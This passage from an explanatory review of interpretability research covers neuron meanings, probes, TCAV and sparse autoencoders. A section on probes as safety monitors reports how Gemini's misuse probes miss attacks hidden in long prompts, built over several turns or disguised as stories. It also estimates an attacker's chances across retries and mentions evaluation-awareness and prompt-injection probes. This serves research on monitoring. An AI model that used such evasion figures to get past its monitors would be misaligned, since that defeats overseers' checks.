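Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts training with one meaning and develops further meanings from it. In his example, a language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think that "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, because the connection lies in how the neuron developed.

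Under superposition, almost any concept could share a neuron with almost any other, so knowing one meaning gives no clue to the rest, whereas under recursive generalisation the main meaning suggests where to look for others. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes an example of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

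For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in many current models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive outputs, so Cammarata assesses each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

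### The technical paper

The companion paper promised in Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It reports experiments on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of MLP neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

To test how many neurons matter at once, researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's strong activations account for most of its influence, so a description that fits only those activations could still capture most of what the neuron does.

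Tigges and colleagues then looked at the connections that drive each neuron and at how later parts of the network use its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This is stronger evidence than a collection of passages that activate the neuron, because it concerns what the neuron does in the network. They concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

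Finally, AI agents studied individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
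- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the activations predicted for a rarely active neuron can be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000, and the model misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 ordinary passages, the model would flag about 51, of which only about one would activate the neuron. The substitution test is harder to pass because the predictions must be good enough to replace the neuron.

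Other teams have found similar evidence. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

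### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

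This objection matters because almost any set of things has something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, then reveals that all of them come from Italy. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated things can share a hidden pattern, but it also shows how easily a clever reader could find a pattern where there is none. If an analyst may use any description, however abstract, finding "one main job" for a neuron may reflect the analyst's ingenuity more than what the neuron does.

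Cammarata accepts part of this. In a note to the essay, he writes that the share of single-job neurons depends on how the analyst treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Weak activations often show that a neuron responds to a wider range of things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and that why things share a neuron matters more. HeadTopics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars.

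The best answer to the objection is to test descriptions on new cases. A description made up to fit a random mix of cases should fail to predict what else activates the neuron. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are therefore more persuasive than the 90% figure, although they come from the same company and concern another model. They do not show how many functions a neuron has, because one accurate description can list several.

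A V-shape neuron would be awkward to use for many safety purposes even if everyone agreed that it served a single function, because an engineer could not tell from that neuron alone whether the network has detected a car.

### How much has changed since 2023?

The blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is important, points out that the large jump from 1.7% of neurons to 90% compares two figures that measure different things.

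| | 2023 project | Recent GPT-2 XL sample | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assessed | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counted as success | Simulated activations with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Success in 2023 was measured by a numerical prediction test, while the recent figures depend on a judgement about meaning. Counting each pole separately also makes a high figure easier to reach. If a neuron has one job when its output is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative, both poles pass despite the neuron having two meanings.

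The GPT-2 XL sample comes closest to a fair comparison because it concerns the same model. Sampling error, at about 4 percentage points either way, is too small to explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The rise therefore comes from some combination of better tools and an easier criterion, and nobody has published figures that separate the two. Researchers could separate them by applying the 2023 scoring method to the new descriptions, or the new criterion to the old ones.

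The technical paper's figures may also make neurons in general look better than they are. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the one expert that processes every token. Once inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with the 7.8% reported for the other experts. A more efficient selection rule reduced this to 12%.

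The group also compared models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The trend was the same in the other three families of conventional models, though in one of them the number rose only 1.4-fold. These results come from a first post by a little-known group, which did not test how many functions each neuron has. The group plans to test the 90% claim next.

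### Readable neurons and unread combinations

Even if every neuron had a correct label, a reader might still not know what the network would do. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but labelling each neuron separately does not rule it out. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

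Researchers can find groups of neurons that work together when they know what they are looking for. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains a particular city, and found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. So a fact spread across many neurons can still be readable, at least once a researcher has chosen the fact.

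Some concepts may not have their own neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, models trained to imitate an MLP block using a larger set of learned features. It reports that many of these features are equivalent to individual neurons. The rest vary between training runs but include many other interpretable concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a follow-up on practical uses, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Both results suggest that a complete account would need combinations of neurons as well as single neurons.

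Other critics doubt that the essay changes much about the larger problem. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata is more hopeful. He argues that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so progress should speed up as more neurons are explained, though he says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative.

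Even on his figures, the unexplained part is a problem for assurance. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The tests also favour ordinary inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A 2.9% rise in average loss is little evidence of how a model behaves in those situations, because the model could fail badly on one input in a million without visibly changing the average.

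## How is a concept that people have already named located in a network?

Researchers can start with a concept instead of starting with a neuron and looking for a concept that fits it. They collect examples that contain the concept and examples that don't, record the activation vector for each, and fit a weight to every neuron so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The weights form a direction, like the "dog" direction in the four-neuron example. Researchers call the fitted classifier a probe and the approach supervised, because people supply the correct answers.

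### From labelled examples to a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activation vectors of the examples with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts the second average from the first.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, both of which respond more strongly to brighter photographs. The researcher fits a direction to the first four photographs below and then tries it on the fifth (the numbers are invented):

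| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score with weights (2, −1) | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dim | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog, bright | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| No dog, dim | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| No dog, bright | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| New photograph: no dog, very bright | 6 | 7 | 5 | −1 |

The average is (4, 2) with a dog and (2, 3) without one, so the difference of means is (2, −1). A threshold of 3.5 classifies the first four photographs correctly, but the very bright photograph scores 5 and is wrongly classified as containing a dog.

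Logistic regression, the other common method, finds the weights by training. It turns the weighted sum into a probability that the concept is present:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here a is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is an offset. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to raise the probability for examples with the concept and lower it for examples without it. On these four photographs, the ratio of the weights approaches 1 to −1, because subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's cancels the effect of brightness. The new photograph then scores −1, which is correct.

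Neither method gives a uniquely correct dog direction, because the two measure different things. The difference of means estimates how the activations change when a dog is present, while logistic regression fits the weights that best separate activations with a dog from those without.

The difference of means can work with very few examples if they are well matched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to look for a direction that tracks whether a model is facing a test or real use. Each pair presented the same task in both framings, so the effect of the task largely cancelled out. In five of the six models, the direction separated the framings best in the middle or later layers, but in the sixth it was close to chance in all but the first few layers.

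Researchers usually look for a concept in several layers, and in language models at several token positions as well. Barez and colleagues describe such a search for the direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Trying many options makes it more likely that one will work by chance, so researchers need to run the final check on examples they didn't use in the search.

### How many neurons does a concept need?

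Researchers can also use fitted weights to count how many neurons carry a concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this in *Net2Vec* for AlexNet, a 2012 image network, using the same labelled photographs as Network Dissection. They call each neuron a filter.

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi recorded which filters were strongly active at each point in a photograph. They then learned a weight for each filter so that the weighted sum predicted which pixels belonged to the concept. They judged the result by Network Dissection's overlap score on photographs not used in training.

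The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of the 682 concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training photographs, so a single filter may have done better only because there was too little data to fit hundreds of weights.

Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the filters with the largest weights and refitted those weights. About 15 of the fifth layer's 256 filters were nearly enough to recognise whether a photograph contained a scene concept, and 50 were enough for most other categories of concept. Performance at outlining a concept peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

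This is the most literal case of a concept tied to a cluster of neurons, but the clusters overlap. One filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts. Switching off the "sheep" cluster would probably also damage the network's recognition of horses.

The counts also describe what a classifier needs to read the concept, which may differ from what the network uses. They come from one old network, and Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that a newer design might need fewer neurons for each concept.

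### Is the network's answer sensitive to the concept?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that also uses the network's later layers. They call a fitted direction a concept activation vector.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The researcher fits a direction v that separates photographs of striped things from random photographs, and scales it to length 1. For each zebra photograph, the researcher calculates a gradient, which lists how fast the "zebra" output would rise if each neuron's activation increased slightly. The dot product of v and this gradient is the directional derivative, the rate at which the "zebra" output would rise if the activations moved slightly towards "striped".

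TCAV score = (zebra photographs with a positive derivative) / (all zebra photographs)

Here is the calculation for five photographs and v = (0.6, 0.8), again with invented numbers:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.5 | No |
| 5 | (3.0, 0.5) | 2.2 | Yes |

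The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 5, although its derivative is 11 times smaller. If a different batch of random photographs had turned v by 13 degrees, to about (0.4, 0.92), the derivative for photograph 2 would have been slightly negative and the score would have dropped to 0.6. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance in the scores, which more data may not remove.

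Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues fitted each concept's direction many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They accepted a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed reliably from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as a comparison with directions fitted only to random photographs, whose average score is often very close to 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed the test.

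Passing the test shows that a concept's score is consistent, but the concept may still be unimportant. For example, 500 scores that average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 pass easily, even though the concept raises the output in barely more than half the photographs.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the test results for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they reported.

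They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. A type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this said she would want the model to give the aneurysm less weight. For a safety engineer, this may be the best use of TCAV, because it suggested a specific fault to investigate.

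A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out what happens when a concept is removed altogether.

### What does a successful probe show?

An accurate probe is evidence that the network's activations correlate with the concept, but the network may not use the information that the probe reads. Some of the accuracy may also come from what the probe itself has learned. A powerful enough classifier could learn to recognise dogs from raw pixels, but that would not mean the pixels represent the concept of a dog.

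Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that is now standard. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

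| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the second memorises random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a concept is located. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

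Control tasks rely on the assumption that success on random tags is due only to the probe, but any probe can memorise tags more easily when the activations clearly identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after a method that seemed highly selective by other measures scored 74% on a control task.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

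Even a selective probe can find a direction that gives no control over the output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model is about to state something false. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected no answers in any of the seven models. The network may not use that direction, or it may use it but lack the information needed to answer correctly, which pushing the activations could not supply. In either case, the probe could still be used to warn users of false answers.

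### Do different examples give the same direction?

If a concept had one location in a network, two reasonable sets of examples should both lead to it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used the same network with two well-known collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

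They first repeated Network Dissection's labelling on 123 neurons, and 60 of them received very different labels with ADE20k than with Pascal. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They then fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection and compared each concept's two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, so the two "dog" vectors, for example, might be almost at right angles.

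The directions still worked on photographs from their own collections. On average, a direction scored a random example of the concept above a random non-example around 90% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a layer with many neurons, very different weights can separate the same two groups, and each fit also picks up any other differences between them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because of the makeup of the collections. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

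An engineer who reports that a network "has a pedestrian direction" should say which photographs were used to find it, because if they came from sunny streets, the direction may partly track sunlight. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. For a safety claim, the examples should also resemble the conditions in which the network will be used.

They also question whether some concepts can explain a network's answers at all. In their tests, toilets and showers were harder for classifiers to learn than the category "bathroom", so a network may well recognise bathrooms in another way, even though these objects seem a natural explanation.

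### Probes as safety monitors

A probe that reliably detects something dangerous can be useful even if it doesn't explain the network. Companies now use probes to watch for people trying to misuse language models. Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running a model, which has already computed the activations they use. By comparison, the separate text classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to that cost.

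In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The simplest probe calculates a weighted sum for each token and averages the results over the whole prompt. The team compared it with more complex probes and with language models that read the prompt and classify it.

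| | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks newly disguised as stories missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
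| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens, which dilutes the attack. Suppose an attack of 50 tokens scores 4 per token and harmless text scores −1. With 50 harmless tokens around it, the average is 1.5, and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, a typical length in these tests, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

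The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower an attack's score. But a long prompt contains many more windows, and any of them could cause a false alarm. One of the other designs caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The best probes performed about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two, though the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and the language model classified the uncertain 8%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) supports combining them this way. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly as hard to fool as separate classifiers, and it shared fewer mistakes with them than they shared with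 each other. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct.

As a guard, this probe misses about one short attack in 12, which is far worse than the one-in-a-million failure rate in the earlier driving example. Attackers can also try again. If each newly disguised attack has a 42% chance of getting past the probe and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an 80% chance of succeeding within three tries. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

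### Inputs unlike the training examples

How well a probe works on new kinds of input depends partly on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept covered several kinds of conversation. For example, failures to follow an instruction included refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, and embellishing a text.

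Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. With real conversations, the typical AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations but only 0.59 for following instructions, which is not much better than chance. Probes trained and tested on the same kinds of conversation reached about 0.98, so all three concepts were readable. Although people may have one name for "following instructions", a probe trained to detect one way of failing to do so detects other ways poorly.

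Other results are also mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, using the same model. Encoding the activations differently raised this to 0.75. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model has read malicious instructions planted in material such as a web page. These probes transferred well between English and Chinese, and stayed above 0.95 against attacks designed to evade them.

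Small numerical differences between computers are a lesser concern. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), they changed fewer than one in 1,000 of a probe's classifications of prompts.

Checkervarty suggests listing, before deployment, the kinds of conversation that a concept covers, generating examples of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. This would expose a probe that has learned only part of the concept, unless the missing part involves kinds of conversation that nobody listed.

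## How are concepts that nobody named in advance found?

All the methods in the previous section start with a concept someone has already named. Even an excellent probe for "pedestrian" can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for, which could be the cause of a failure. Unsupervised methods search activation vectors for recurring patterns without using labels, and people or language models name the patterns afterwards.

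### Grouping a neuron's strongest activations

One way to find such concepts is to start with a neuron that has several meanings. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. For each neuron they examined, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly, recorded the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer for each one, and grouped the photographs that produced similar activations across the layer.

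Here is a version with three neurons and four photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on a table | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Apples in a bowl | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Football match | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Baseball game | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Neurons 2 and 3 separate the apples from the sports scenes, but neuron 1 does not because it is equally active for all four photographs. The average vector is (9, 7.5, 1.5) for the apples and (9, 1.5, 7.5) for the sports scenes. Scaling each average to length 1 gives a direction for each concept.

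One of the real neurons responded to apples and sports scenes in this way. Three photographs with a net-like pattern also activated it strongly, but O'Mahony and colleagues discarded any group of fewer than five photographs, so they got no direction for nets. They also had to choose how different two groups must be to count as separate. For a neuron that responded to underwater photographs, one setting separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral, while a looser setting merged them. The number of concepts found therefore depends partly on these choices.

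O'Mahony and colleagues checked whether the groups made sense by asking eight people to pick out photographs that belonged to a different concept. All eight were right every time, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small and used only photographs that strongly matched each direction.

O'Mahony and colleagues clustered activation vectors, one for each photograph, and every resulting direction has a weight for each of the 2,048 neurons. The method therefore does not find the "clusters of artificial neurons" in Bloomfield and Rushby's footnote.

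The method also has to be repeated for every neuron, and it uses only that neuron's strongest activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) analyses a whole layer at once and learns from weak activations as well as strong ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a model that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation vector from the network under study into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. This does not change the network. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, which describes data as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary.

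Each dictionary entry, or feature, consists of a direction and a rule for when the feature is active. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, applies these rules. For an activation vector x, the activation of feature i is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The encoder has a separate list of weights wᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each feature. A feature is off when its activation is zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds the results to a fixed vector c:

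rebuilt x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these weights, offsets and directions to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero. The researcher chooses the constant λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope they will be because a network's concepts are also sparse, with only a few relevant to any one input.

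This form of the loss requires every direction to have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking them and lengthening the directions to match. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

### Rebuilding two numbers from three features

Suppose that a layer of a language model has only two neurons, with activations x₁ and x₂, and that training has produced an SAE with three features and no fixed vector:

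| Feature | Direction | Encoder rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
| B | (0, 1) | ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5) |

For the activation vector (3, 4), the rule for A gives 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The rule for B gives 4 − 6 = −2, which also becomes 0. The rule for C gives 7.5 + 10 − 12.5 = 5. The decoder then computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature is enough to rebuild the vector exactly. The same steps for three more vectors give:

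| Activation vector | A | B | C | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (0, 5) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 2 |

The features have no names yet. A researcher might read the passages that activate each one and find that A is active for bridges, B for San Francisco and C for the Golden Gate Bridge. This dictionary describes the vector in the last row poorly, because part of that vector matches none of the active features.

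Setting A to 3 and B to 4 also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. If λ is 1, the penalty makes the loss 7, compared with 5 for using C alone, so the SAE uses C. But the network might produce (3, 4) for a text that mentions a bridge and San Francisco separately. The SAE would still use C, because the sparser description has a lower loss even if the network does not represent the text that way.

The penalty also makes activations too small. Lowering C from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls to 4.75 even though the rebuilt vector is less accurate. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs.

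### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

An SAE with only features A and B could rebuild every vector in the example, but it would represent the Golden Gate Bridge as a mixture of two other concepts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons to give each concept its own entry.

A larger dictionary makes the problem harder, because many combinations of features can rebuild the same vector. Mixing 1.5 of A, 2 of B and 2.5 of C also gives (3, 4). Sparsity makes it possible to choose between them. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from Anthropic, compares this with compressed sensing, the mathematical problem of recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter one. This is impossible in general, but it can work if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.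 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an independent early study, suggests that SAEs may likewise be able to recover concepts stored in superposition, since those concepts are rarely active.

This reasoning depends on superposition being common. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already interpretable, an SAE may sometimes use a lot of computation to describe what we could learn from the neurons directly.

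### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which features are active. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 50, and sets the rest to zero. It does not need a penalty on activation size, so it avoids the shrinkage that such a penalty causes. Its drawback is that it gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of features.

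JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, outputs zero for values below it, and passes values above it through unchanged. For example, a researcher might want to ignore an activation of 0.8 but keep one of 5. With an ordinary ReLU, the encoder has to subtract 0.8 from both, which reduces the strong activation to 4.2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 turns 0.8 into zero and leaves 5 unchanged. Training usually penalises the number of active features instead of their total activation.

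In an ordinary SAE, a large dictionary may replace a general feature with many narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs discourage this by requiring nested groups of features, for example the first 1,000, the first 10,000, and so on, to each reconstruct the activation vector reasonably well on their own. This encourages the early features to capture general concepts and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones.

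### An early demonstration on a small model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave detailed evidence that SAEs could find readable features in a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

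They had first tried to build a language model with readable neurons, so that no SAE would be necessary. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word:

- If the neuron is on for one context only, the network predicts that context's word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is about 0.82.
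- If the neuron is on for two of the contexts, the network always has to guess between two words. Its average loss is about 0.69.

In both cases, the correct word gets an average probability of 50%. But the loss used to train language models penalizes low probabilities heavily, so the neuron with two meanings gets a lower loss. An SAE's loss measures squared error, which does not favor such neurons in the same way.

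One feature in the SAE was active for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights were negative. The neuron that most closely tracked the feature responded to a mixture of other languages. An engineer inspecting neurons one at a time would have been unlikely to find this concept.

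The match was imperfect because the feature was inactive for some occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". A second Arabic feature was active at exactly those points. An engineer who used only the first feature to detect Arabic would have missed those occurrences.

One member of the team rated a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons appear to have one meaning if a researcher looks only at the strongest. On a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. The team also gave Claude a written description of each feature or neuron and asked which words that feature or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

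Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the SAE had merely found patterns in the training text. They shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the richer features in the original depended on what the model had learned. The team also found a close counterpart to the Arabic feature in a second language model, trained on the same data from a different random start.

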